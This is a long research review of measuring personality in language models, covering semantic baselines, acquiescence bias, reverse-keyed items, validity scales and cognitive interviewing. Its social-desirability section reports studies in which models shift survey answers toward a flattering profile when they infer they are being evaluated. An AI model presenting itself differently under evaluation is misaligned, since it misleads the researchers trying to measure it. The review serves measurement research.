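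The researchers then correlated the models' answers with the students' answers to the questionnaire in the prompt, and compared these correlations with those among the students' own scores. For the largest instruction-trained model, the two sets of correlations correlated .81, and regressing the model's set on the students' gave a slope of 1.53. If the correlations for two pairs of scales differed by .20 in the students, they typically differed by about .31 in the model's answers. Only the larger models exaggerated the differences in this way. The smallest models, with slopes of about .5, understated them.

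The model answered differently for a lonely student than for a sociable one because of the students' answers in the prompt and what it inferred from them. Its own disposition was the same for every student, so it cannot explain these correlations.

It is less clear whether the models exaggerate how the attributes themselves are related. Random error in people's answers weakens the correlations between their scores. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each correlation by √(αₓαᵧ), where αₓ and αᵧ are the alphas of the two scales. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the corrected slopes were between 1.19 and 1.39 with one score per questionnaire, and between .62 and .92 with the 16 subscales. Hsu and colleagues favour the first result because some two-item subscales had alphas too low for a trustworthy correction. But giving the Big Five questionnaire a single score mixes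 five dimensions. The models may exaggerate the relationships between attributes, or they may only leave out the noise in human answers. Either explanation fits the finding that personality dimensions correlate more strongly in models' answers than in people's.

Controlling for the similarity between item texts hardly changed the match with the students' correlations. The models must therefore have used other information besides similar wording, such as the learned association that lonely people tend to be less satisfied with their lives. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) similarly concludes that language models capture part of the underlying structure of people's beliefs.

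The semantic theory distinguishes relationships that follow from the meanings of words from those that researchers discover. This distinction is blurred in practice because text contains facts about the world as well as word meanings. Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon illustrate the theory with a text-analysis method that rates "The lawn is wet" as more similar to "It is raining" (.80) than to "The sun is shining" (.44). But the link between rain and wet lawns is a fact about rain, not part of the definition of a wet lawn.

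Hsu and colleagues also compared the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text, for prompts describing people high and low on each subscale. In the largest instruction-trained model, the similarities between the subscales' activation differences roughly matched the human correlations between subscales (r = .66). The base version showed almost no match (r = .13), yet its uncorrected slope was still 1.28. Exaggerated correlations can therefore occur without the internal organisation that this method detects. That organisation, where it exists, could represent knowledge about people just as well as a disposition of the model.

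### Meaning and disposition together

Human personality factors may still reflect more than language. The meanings of "I talk a lot" and "I am talkative" explain why a person gives them the same rating, but not why one person rates both 5 and another rates both 2. A disposition could explain that difference. Yanitski and Westbury add that test developers write items to cover a construct, so items that reflect the same trait should have similar meanings. If the developers understood the trait correctly, items with similar meanings should also receive similar answers.

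Human answers also contain structure that wording does not predict. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study by Kojima and colleagues of 145 psychiatric symptom items in Japanese. A general factor was nearly identical in the wording and in people's answers (congruence of .97), but the narrower factors differed. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed a single factor in the answers but not in the wording, plausibly because they occur together in people although their descriptions differ. Factor scores based on people's answers predicted past diagnoses better than scores weighted by the wording, at least for the general factor.

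In another study, Feraco and Toffalini compared the wording of a questionnaire about character strengths with the answers of 31,697 people. Every factor model that fitted the wording also fitted the answers, but so did about half of the models that did not fit the wording. People's answers can therefore form a factor even when the items do not group together by wording.

### The semantic baseline

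Researchers should report what factors the item wording alone would produce before they interpret factors in a model's answers as traits. Yanitski and Westbury's results provide a rough baseline for the questionnaire they used. If a factor from a chatbot's answers had a congruence of .80 with the human Neuroticism factor, it would match no better than the embeddings did.

Researchers can also compare three tables: the correlations between items in a model's answers (M), the same correlations in people's answers (H), and the semantic similarities of the items (S). The match between M and H after removing S is the partial correlation

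r(MH·S) = (r(MH) − r(MS) × r(HS)) / √[(1 − r(MS)²) × (1 − r(HS)²)]

Suppose M and H correlate .70, M and S correlate .60, and H and S correlate .46. The partial correlation between M and H, controlling for S, is .60, so most of their match remains. However, the similarity measure should detect contradictions, because otherwise a model's ability to tell "I talk a lot" from "I don't talk a lot" would count as structure beyond the wording.

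Even a large partial correlation would not be evidence of a trait. Hsu and colleagues' models still matched the human correlations after a similar correction, even though the differences between respondents came from the students. A stricter baseline would include general knowledge about people. One way to estimate how much this knowledge contributes is to give the same character descriptions to an unrelated model, as Mercer and colleagues did with GPT-4 and Claude.

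A closer resemblance between a model's factors and people's can't settle whether the questionnaire measures a trait in the model, because knowing more about people could also produce it. Researchers should look for structure that neither the wording nor knowledge of people predicts, as the link between insomnia and physical symptoms would have been before anyone had studied patients. For example, training a model to be more cautious might also change its answers to items that are neither similar in meaning nor correlated in people. If the change persisted when researchers paraphrased the items, and the model's behaviour changed in the same way, a disposition would be a serious explanation.

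The rise in warmth scores that Plisiecki and colleagues found after post-training meets part of this standard. The items were the same before and after, so their wording can't explain why the scores rose, though it may explain why the answers to those items rose together.

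## How response bias produces consistent scores

A respondent can also produce consistent scores while paying little attention to the content of the items. Response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of what an item is about. The best-known example is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence has an effect of around 10% in people.

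The effect may be much larger in language models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) argues that response bias accounts for most of the differences between models on standard questionnaires and also explains why those questionnaires look reliable.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues write respondent i's answer to item j as

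xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The key kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's position on the trait is θᵢ (theta), bᵢ is the bias and εᵢⱼ is random error. The bias plays the same role as the answering habit in the random-intercept model of the gavagai answers.

For a forward-keyed item, the expected answer is θᵢ + bᵢ. For a reverse-keyed item, it is 2m − θᵢ + bᵢ. Let F and R be a respondent's average answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before any flipping. Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait, which gives two estimates:

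trait estimate = m + (F − R) / 2

bias estimate = (F + R) / 2 − m

The table applies them to four invented respondents on a Neuroticism scale, where "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

| Respondent | F | R | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Answers 1 to everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Reports some worry | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
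| Reports perfect calm | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first two respondents get a trait estimate of 3 because they don't distinguish between the two kinds of item.

The same logic shows whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in the bias. If the two are independent, with variances σ_θ² and σ_b², then across respondents

Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

With enough items for the random error to average out, F and R each have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b². Their correlation ρ (rho) is therefore (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²), and rearranging gives the share of the systematic differences that comes from bias:

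bias share = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

This share is more robust than the estimates for individual respondents. If nearly everyone rejects an item because of its strong wording, everyone's bias estimate falls, but the correlation between F and R stays the same.

### How 56 models differ

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary models, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each dimension are reverse-keyed. The models answered each item in a new conversation, without a persona and at temperature 0.

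People who agreed more with the forward-keyed Neuroticism items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones. The correlation was −.82, so the bias share was (1 − .82) / 2 = .09. Among the models, the correlation was +.68, for a bias share of (1 + .68) / 2 = .84. Models that gave higher ratings to items about worrying also gave higher ratings to items about keeping their cool. Across the five dimensions, bias made up 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. The models' correlations stayed between +.55 and +.74 after excluding five models that gave the same number for all 300 items.

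These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 84% of a given model's Neuroticism score is bias. If all the models were equally calm, the bias share would be 100%, however small the biases were. In this sample, the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, so there is little sign that they share a strong disposition. But half of the open-weight models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and larger proprietary models can give different results. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports an average Conscientiousness score of 4.69 for GPT-5 on the Big Five Inventory. In the standard 44-item version, four of the nine Conscientiousness items are reverse-keyed, so a model that strongly agreed with everything would score 3.2. GPT-5 must have answered the reverse-keyed items differently from the others.

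### Why reliability depends on the keying

Suppose models differ only in how readily they agree with statements, and this makes their answers to any two of ten items correlate .60. If all ten items are forward-keyed, alpha is .94. If five are reverse-keyed and the models give exactly the same answers, reverse-scoring those five changes the sign of their correlations with the forward-keyed items. The scale has 20 pairs of items keyed alike and 25 keyed in opposite directions, so the average correlation becomes (20 × .60 − 25 × .60) / 45 = −.07, and alpha drops to −1.67.

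To see whether real answers follow this pattern, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk preference to the five personality scales. Some were questionnaires, and others were tasks that involved choosing between gambles. The same reasoning applies to the gambles, because a model that always picks option B looks like a risk-taker if B is always the risky one. The risky option therefore has to be A in some problems and B in others.

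Across the 29 instruments, the models' internal consistency depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items (r = −.95). Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had an average inter-item correlation of .61 and alphas of .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero, and one task had an alpha of −.52. The relationship was much weaker in people (r = −.41), whose answers remained consistent on balanced instruments. Contreras's alpha for Extraversion dropped steeply once he included the reverse-keyed items, which fits this pattern.

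The keying also affects the scores themselves. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the expected score after flipping is

score = θ + b(1 − 2p)

On a five-point questionnaire, a model that answers 4 to every item scores 4 if all the items are forward-keyed, 3 if the scale is balanced and 2 if all the items are reverse-keyed. A researcher could make it look neurotic or calm just by choosing the items. Meyer and colleagues computed each model's profile once from forward-keyed items and once from reverse-keyed items, and the two profiles differed substantially even for leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The difference was larger for risk preference than for personality.

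### How far the result extends

The correlation between keying and consistency stayed between −.83 and −.95 when Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they read its answer from generated text or from the option probabilities, and whether they reversed the order of the options. Splitting the models by size changed the correlation by at most .09. Language models often mishandle negation, which could make them agree with both "I worry" and "I don't worry", but leaving out the negated items barely changed the results for personality.

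Larger open-weight models were slightly less biased, though the relationship was not statistically significant for any dimension. The proprietary models did better, matching the median person's bias on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness and showing about twice as much on Openness and Extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average answers of all the people, which they prefer because averaging removes random error. Even the proprietary models look clearly more biased in that comparison. But averaging also cancels real biases when some people habitually agree and others habitually disagree, so the comparison with the median person seems fairer to the models.

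The bias runs towards agreement in some models and away from it in others, so a general tendency to please the user can't explain the pattern. Studies of yes/no questions also found no common direction. Braun tested 37,975 question variants and found that models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leanings towards "yes" in some models and "no" in others. Nobody has established what causes these differences.

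Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only post-trained models, each in a single default state at temperature 0, and only on personality and risk. The restriction to a default state matters for studies in which one model plays many characters, because a bias that is the same for every character can't create correlations between characters. Their result therefore doesn't account for the structure that Serapio-García and colleagues found, unless the bias changes with the character description or the prompt format.

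The authors also warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, and one of them has evidence that models differ in more than bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality. They divided the variance of the ratings into agreement between models, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's own reactions to particular words, and noise. The models' own reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, and the best predictor of a model's reactions on one quality was its own reactions on the others.

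This is good evidence that models differ in how they respond to content, but weaker evidence of dispositions, because Kriegmair and Wulff have not tested whether the differences carry over to other contexts or predict behaviour. Their bias term also captures only a uniform shift up or down. If one model uses both ends of the scale more than the others, its ratings will be too high for some words and too low for others, and the analysis will treat this response style as individuality.

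### Social desirability survives balanced items

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, differs from the biases discussed so far. A model that answers so as to look calm rejects "I worry about things" and accepts "I keep my cool". Like the last respondent in the table above, it gets an extreme trait estimate and shows no bias. Balancing the items therefore doesn't remove social desirability, and Meyer and colleagues count it as trait variance, so their figure of 81% to 90% doesn't include it.

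An early sign of social desirability bias appeared in *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), where OpenAI's GPT scored higher than people on a test of impression management. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, were the first to demonstrate the bias on Big Five surveys. They gave models a 100-item questionnaire in batches of varying size, starting a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 items at a time instead of one, its Conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its Neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. All five dimensions moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations.

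The other models' scores shifted in the same direction when the batch grew from one item to ten. The shifts ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 0.98 for Llama 3. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them or changing the temperature made little difference.

Salecha and colleagues think the models infer that someone is evaluating them. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized five items as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items, even when it saw only one item. This supports their explanation, although naming the test could also make a model reproduce typical answers to it without trying to make a good impression.

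Acquiescence explains little of the shift. The average shift was 0.81 points on the standard questionnaire, which mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, 0.76 with only forward-keyed items, and 0.38 with only reverse-keyed items. If increased agreement had caused the difference between 0.81 and 0.38, the standard questionnaire's shift should have fallen between the other two. The negations in the reverse-keyed version may instead have weakened the effect.

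These results complicate the findings of Meyer and colleagues, who mainly tested one item at a time. GPT-4's scores were also fairly close to the midpoint in that condition. Models may have clustered there partly because a single item gives them little reason to present a flattering character. When Meyer and colleagues repeated the test on open-weight models with earlier items visible, consistency still depended on the keying, but they tested the proprietary models only one item at a time.

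### What later studies add

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, repeated the comparison with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Four models answered as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when the model saw all the items together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. But on the drinking questionnaire, the same model reported more alcohol use when it saw all the items together.

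O'Malley cautions that the longer prompt could have changed the answers for reasons unrelated to evaluation. His reference figures suggest that seeing the whole questionnaire may have helped the models portray an ordinary person more realistically. The average depression score in the general population is about 3, so the answers to isolated items described an implausibly ill person. In all 14 combinations, the healthier, more flattering answers were also closer to the published human average.

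Telling models directly to make a good impression removes some of this ambiguity. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 characters with known Big Five profiles, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. On a normal rating scale, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and dimension. When the models instead had to choose which of two about equally desirable statements from different dimensions described the character better, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

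The paired format recovered the characters' assigned profiles less accurately than the rating scale did, though the correlations mostly stayed at .50 or above. This may be partly because the paired format had only 30 answers, while the rating scale had 60. The experiment shows that models can fake a good impression on request and that matched pairs make this harder. It doesn't measure how much models fake a good impression without being asked.

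Asking indirectly seems less promising. Some surveys ask people to judge invented cases instead of stating their attitudes, for example by rating whether a wage is fair for a worker whose gender, nationality and experience vary at random. This hides the study's purpose, so people are less inclined to give socially desirable answers. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in eleven language models. Instruction-tuned models tended to favour marginalised groups in these cases, though less explicit tests still found bias against those groups. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a group triggers answers the models learned in post-training. The method may therefore make models more likely to give socially desirable answers.

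### Borrowing validity scales from clinical tests

Clinical psychologists have long had patients who answer "true" to everything or deny every problem. Tests such as the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) include validity scales that detect these patterns, and clinicians check those scales before interpreting the other results. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (April 2026), Cacioli proposed screening language models' self-reports in the same way.

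He applied the idea to reports of confidence, not personality. Twenty models answered questions and then decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer. One index measures how often a model keeps wrong answers, and another measures how often it withdraws correct ones. If a model keeps every answer, its confidence signal carries no information, however accurate the answers are.

A response pattern can come from the researcher's software, as the proposal's own history shows. The April paper reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inverted, meaning it tended to withdraw right answers and keep wrong ones. In November, Cacioli withdrew this finding in *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 questions in one part of the test, and the software had recorded the refusals as confident errors. In the corrected analysis, 15 models passed, four were indeterminate,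 and only DeepSeek-R1 failed, because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers. The verdicts also depended on the format. Three Gemma models passed with the keep-or-withdraw question, but on another test their confidence ratings from 0 to 100 hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Only part of this method can transfer to personality questionnaires. Researchers can't check whether confidence goes with correct answers, because items like "I worry about things" have no correct answer, but they can still check for fixed or contradictory answers. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) did this with two of the MMPI's own scales. It excluded Falcon-7B Instruct because the model answered "true" to 96% of the statements, and found that alphas were untrustworthy in models whose answers to related items often conflicted.

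Vasiliuk and colleagues call the MMPI a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models. Their main evidence is that scores moved in the expected direction when the prompt described a more depressed or anxious character. Like the similar experiment by Serapio-García and colleagues, this shows that the test measures the character in the prompt. A model that plays an invented patient consistently will pass every check for contradictory answers.

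### What balanced items cannot show

Researchers can use balanced items and a bias term to measure a habit of agreeing and expose inflated alphas, but only if they score the items correctly. An earlier audit of simulated survey respondents flipped people's answers to 13 reverse-keyed items but not the models' answers. *Probable but Not Valid* revises that audit, and the correction changed the ranking of the models.

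Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale for half of the existing items, which takes less work than writing reverse-keyed ones. Nobody has tested this yet. It should cancel a preference for high numbers or for the last option, but not a preference for the word "agree", because the model would choose that word at either end of the scale.

These methods can show that a model answers "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" the same way, but not why, or what the items meant to it. One model might reject both because it always chooses 1. Another might reject both because it takes them to presuppose feelings and describes itself as having none. Only the second has responded to the content, but both models get a trait estimate of 3 and a bias estimate of −2.

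The Pinocchio Axis showed that models differ in whether they present themselves as having experiences, so some of what Meyer and colleagues call response bias on the personality items may be a consistent position on that question. This can't explain all of the bias, because it was larger on the risk measures than on the personality scales, and choosing between two gambles doesn't require feelings. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding statements that are plainly true of a language model, such as "I can process text". A model that only denies having feelings would agree with these statements, while one that rejects items regardless of content would not.

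## How cognitive interviewing finds out what an item means to people

When a person disagrees with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", a researcher can ask what they had in mind. Survey researchers began using such follow-up questions, called probes, systematically in the 1980s, when they borrowed ideas from cognitive psychology to find the causes of errors in survey answers.

### Four stages of answering an item

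Most interviewers use a model by the survey researcher Roger Tourangeau and his colleagues that divides answering into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. The table shows these steps for "tends to find fault with others", a reverse-keyed Agreeableness item from the BFI-10, a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The probes in the table come from survey guidelines by Cibelli Hibben and de Jong.

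| Stage | What the respondent does | How this item could fail | Typical probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Works out what the item asks and links its words to concepts | Counts silent criticism when the researcher meant only spoken criticism | "How would you put that question in your own words?" |
| Retrieval | Searches memory and fills in missing details | Remembers only last week's family quarrel | "How did you arrive at your answer?" |
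| Judgement | Weighs the memories and combines them into an estimate | Treats the quarrel as typical because it comes to mind easily | "How sure are you of your answer?" |
| Response | Fits the estimate to an answer option and may edit it | Thinks 4 is accurate but chooses 2 to seem kinder | "How difficult was it for you to pick a response?" |

Mason, Pownall and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Lay Perceptions of Psychological Measures*, describe a respondent who changed their mind while filling in the BFI-10. The respondent later explained that the item about finding fault had brought to mind relatives who had been extremely critical that week. The respondent had found fault with them too, privately and in conversation at home. You couldn't tell from the score whether the answer described a lasting disposition or that week's events.

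People can also reason the same way and give different answers. Wolf tested a yes/no item that asked whether one experience of love or compassion had stood out for the respondent above all others. Two respondents thought of their loving relationships in general and named no particular event, but one answered yes and the other no.

### How researchers run the interviews

CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing* explains that interviewers choose respondents for particular qualities instead of drawing a random sample. In *The Serendiptionnaire*, Binst and Smets (2026) developed a questionnaire about lucky discoveries on platforms such as Instagram and Spotify. They interviewed 27 people in three rounds of nine, and the respondents differed in age, education, country of birth and command of English. This fits the usual guidance of at least two rounds with 5 to 15 interviews in each.

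Thinking aloud feels unnatural to most people, so they practise first. In one common exercise, they count the windows in their home while describing what they see. The interviewer then says as little as possible. In the study by Mason and colleagues, the interviewer kept the camera off to avoid giving cues, and waited for ten seconds of silence before asking people to keep talking.

Interviewers use follow-up questions, called probes, to learn what respondents have left unsaid. They prepare some probes in advance for problems they expect, such as a word with several meanings, and improvise others when a respondent hesitates or seems to contradict an earlier answer. Interviewers who probe only when they notice trouble will miss respondents who confidently misread an item. Probing right after each item captures what people remember of their thinking while it is recent, but it can change how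 they answer later items. Waiting until the end avoids this, but by then people may have forgotten what they were thinking.

Researchers then code the transcripts for problems such as vague wording, two questions in one item or a missing answer option. They revise the items and test the new wording on new people. In Binst and Smets's study, one respondent took "outside my typical preferences" to mean content she would rather not see, so the researchers changed the phrase to "different from my typical preferences". She was interviewed in the last round, so they did not test the change on new respondents.

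Gordon Willis, who has written several guides to the method, distinguishes reparative interviews, which aim to find and fix faulty items, from descriptive ones, which document what items mean to respondents. Binst and Smets were repairing items, but they also documented differences in interpretation that they had no reason to remove. For example, two people took "interest" to mean an existing taste and "curiosity" to mean openness to something new, while a third reversed these meanings, but both readings suited the scale. Rewording an item in an established questionnaire makes new answers hard to compare with old ones, so description may be the only practical option.

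### Why interviews come before factor analysis

Scale developers usually define the construct, draft items, ask experts to review them, interview a few respondents and run a pilot before they collect enough answers for a factor analysis. Gehlbach and Brinkworth (2011), in *Measure Twice, Cut Down Error*, likewise have developers get potential respondents' input while writing and revising items. One reason for this order is that rewording an item can change its correlations with the others, so a developer who interviews people last may have to repeat the factor analysis.

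The other reason is that a few interviews can expose misreadings that a correlation matrix doesn't show. If everyone misreads an item in the same way, their answers to it may still correlate with their answers to the other items. Wolf points out that statistical models might not detect such misreadings, especially if they affect many items. Tests of measurement invariance can help only if one group misreads the item more than another. If an item has a low loading, researchers can't tell why from the loading alone, so they might delete an item that covers an important part of the construct and only needed clearer wording.

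Small samples are enough to find common misreadings. If a share p of people misread an item, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen respondents does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of people misread an item in the same way, ten interviews have a 94% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 40% if only 5% of people do. The interviewer also has to recognise the misreading. Ten interviews can therefore show that an item has a problem, as one open question did for "gavagai", but they give only a rough idea of how common the problem is.

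### Larger samples and a rule for accepting items

Wolf and her colleague Ann Taves developed the response-process-evaluation method to find out how many people understood each item and whether a revision had improved it. The method moves the probes into an online survey. *The Response-Process-Evaluation Method* presented it in a methods journal in 2025, and Wolf's dissertation describes the procedure in detail.

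Respondents answer an item, define its key term, restate the item in their own words and describe what they were thinking of. At least two researchers read all of a person's replies together and code the item as understood, likely understood, likely not understood, not understood or unclear from the replies. They test the item on five people at a time, revising it when people misread it and trying the new version on another five. Wolf tentatively recommends accepting an item once 20 people have responded to the final wording and at least 80% of them understood or likely understood it. Unclear cases don't count towards the percentage.

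The item about love or compassion went through six versions. The researchers first dropped "love", because some people described only love and others only compassion. They wanted to know about compassion the respondent had felt for others, but people then described compassion they had received or witnessed. One wrote about a landlord who had rented them a house despite their bad credit. Wolf estimates that about a quarter of people would have misunderstood this version. The final version asked for a specific experience of feeling compassion "for the suffering of others", with the part about standing out underlined, and 19 of 20 people understood it.

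The 80% rule is fairly lenient. If 16 of 20 people understand an item, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population who understand it runs from about 58% to 92%. An item that only 70% of people understand would still have about a 24% chance of reaching 16 out of 20. A mediocre item also gets several chances to pass if researchers keep revising and retesting it.

Even so, the rule is better than just mentioning that the researchers "conducted interviews". Researchers who follow it publish each item's intended meaning, the population they tested, the percentage who understood the item and the common misreadings, so others can judge whether the item suits their own respondents. The main drawback is that nobody can ask a follow-up question when a written reply is unclear. Wolf cites a comparison in which unscripted follow-up questions in laboratory interviews produced the most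 useful information.

### Problems with published scales

Mason and colleagues tested whether people still misunderstand items in famous questionnaires. Their study was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before data collection began. They interviewed 23 people aged 20 to 68 who had no research training and had not seen the questionnaires before. Ten people completed the BFI-10, seven the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, and six the Need for Cognition Scale, which measures how much people enjoy effortful thinking.

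The researchers coded what people said about each item while thinking aloud. Problems made up 35% of the codes for Need for Cognition, 29% for the BFI-10 and 24% for self-esteem. These figures overstate how often people misunderstood the items, because they include stumbling over words while reading aloud. Of 288 codes, 47 were for trouble understanding an item, such as asking for more information, and only 21 were for misinterpreting one.

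Mason and colleagues included the Need for Cognition scale because of its strong statistical record. Yet all six respondents had trouble with an item about feeling relief rather than satisfaction after mental effort, perhaps because people can feel both.

The two Extraversion items in the BFI-10 also differed sharply in how many people had a problem with them, five of ten for "is reserved" and none for "is outgoing, sociable". Both items had very high loadings on the same component when GPT-4 rated invented characters in the study by de Winter and his co-authors, so loadings that high don't show that people find both items clear.

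In the interviews afterwards, several respondents said they had more than one self to report on. One noticed going into "work mode" for some items and "personal history mode" for others. Another wanted to know whether their boss's judgement counted, or their family's, or someone else's. A third guessed that the self-esteem scale produced a "depression score" and wanted to make clear that they were not depressed, an example of editing at the response stage.

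One person later wrote to the researchers about a different survey, on eating meat. This respondent had been eating less meat because of the cost of living, but their answers made it look as if the reason was concern for the environment. They had apparently understood the questions and answered truthfully, so the mistake would have been in the researcher's explanation of the answers.

The coding itself was not very reliable. Two people independently coded half of the responses and agreed on 61% of them. Some agreement occurs by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

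κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was .28, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about 46% of responses by chance. Mason and colleagues attribute the low value to a few categories covering most responses. That can lower kappa, but the coders still initially disagreed on almost four in ten responses. They settled these cases by discussion, so another team might have reported quite different problem rates. *Cognitive Interviews* (2025), a set of recommendations for health questionnaires, also notes that practitioners broadly agree on the method's aims but differ considerably in how they carry it out.

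### Whether people know why they answered

Cognitive interviewing depends on people being able to report what went on in their minds. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave strong reasons to doubt this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

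In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their answers from general ideas about what is plausible, rather than observing them.

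A respondent who habitually agrees with statements could give a sensible answer to the probe "Why did you choose 4?" every time without noticing the habit. Interviews are therefore a poor way to detect the response biases that balanced items can expose.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report information accurately while they are attending to it and holding it in short-term memory. Putting such a thought into words should not change the thinking, even if the person has to translate an image into words first. Asking people for reasons or for a general account of their methods often requires information they never attended to, so they have to infer an answer. This is less of a problem for the probe "What does 'reserved' mean to you?", which asks about the content of a thought instead of its cause.

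One of their examples is a boy who had learned to predict rewards from visual patterns. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. They pressed him, and he gave a description that didn't match the patterns. By contrast, when people in a card-sorting experiment stated the rule they were following on each trial, they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

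The two papers conflict less than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, as well as the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon reply that these are the things their theory expects people to report accurately. Nisbett and Wilson also say that their studies don't rule out accurate reports by someone who pays close attention to a process as it happens.

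Ericsson and Simon's reply supports thinking aloud and immediate questions about meaning. It is less helpful for automatic answers, which leave little in short-term memory to report. People may answer some personality items this way. One of Mason's respondents remarked that "at a gut level, everybody knows where they are", and 39 of the 288 codes recorded that someone had not said enough while thinking aloud. The textbook chapter *Cognitive interviews* suggests using experiments that vary the item to study the parts of the process that people can't observe in themselves. Ericsson and Simon's reply also rests on a theory of human memory, so it may not hold for interviews with language models.

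Probes can also create the problems they seem to reveal. A respondent who had no trouble with "reserved" may begin to doubt its meaning when an interviewer asks for a definition, and may then look for difficulties in later items. Some people understand a question but struggle to paraphrase it. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong recommend using few probes and wording them in a balanced way, such as asking whether an item was easy or difficult. They also warn that interviews can miss problems that arise when people answer quickly or carelessly, because people in an interview probably think harder than ordinary survey respondents.

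### What a well-understood item leaves open

Even perfect comprehension would not show that the answers have a common cause. The compassion item belongs to an inventory of unusual experiences, such as seeming to leave one's body or being aware of dreaming while asleep. Its developers tested whether people understood each item, but did not assume that a single attribute caused all these experiences. People could also understand every item on an extraversion scale as intended, yet their answers to different items could be unrelated. Finding out whether the answers vary together requires correlating the answers of many respondents.

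Interviews can show that two groups read an item differently, which casts doubt on a comparison between them, but they can't establish that the comparison is fair. Both groups might take "is talkative" to mean "speaks a lot", while one requires much more talking before choosing "agree". A few interviews might suggest this difference, but they can't show that the groups have equal loadings and intercepts.

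Cognitive interviews may also work differently across groups. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe a study in which probes asking for direct opinions about a survey letter worked well with Spanish and Russian speakers, but less well with Chinese and Korean speakers. If one group reports fewer problems, its members may have understood the items better or been less willing to criticise them.

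## Whether a language model can be interviewed about its answers

A language model's replies to an interviewer may not describe how it arrived at a rating, even though they are often more fluent than a person's. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that ran full cognitive interviews with models about their self-reports and then factor-analysed the answers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which models explained other kinds of answers.

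### The four stages in a model

Comprehension has a fairly clear counterpart in language models, since a model converts the words of an item into activations that depend on their meaning in context. Models can often recognise which construct an established item measures, but in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* their F1 scores fell to between .05 and .11 on scenarios that gave fewer clues.

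Retrieval works differently in people and language models. People who rate "I like to go to parties" can remember parties they went to, whereas a model in a new conversation has no parties to remember and usually no record of its earlier conversations. It can draw only on the prompt and its training, which may have included the questionnaire itself.

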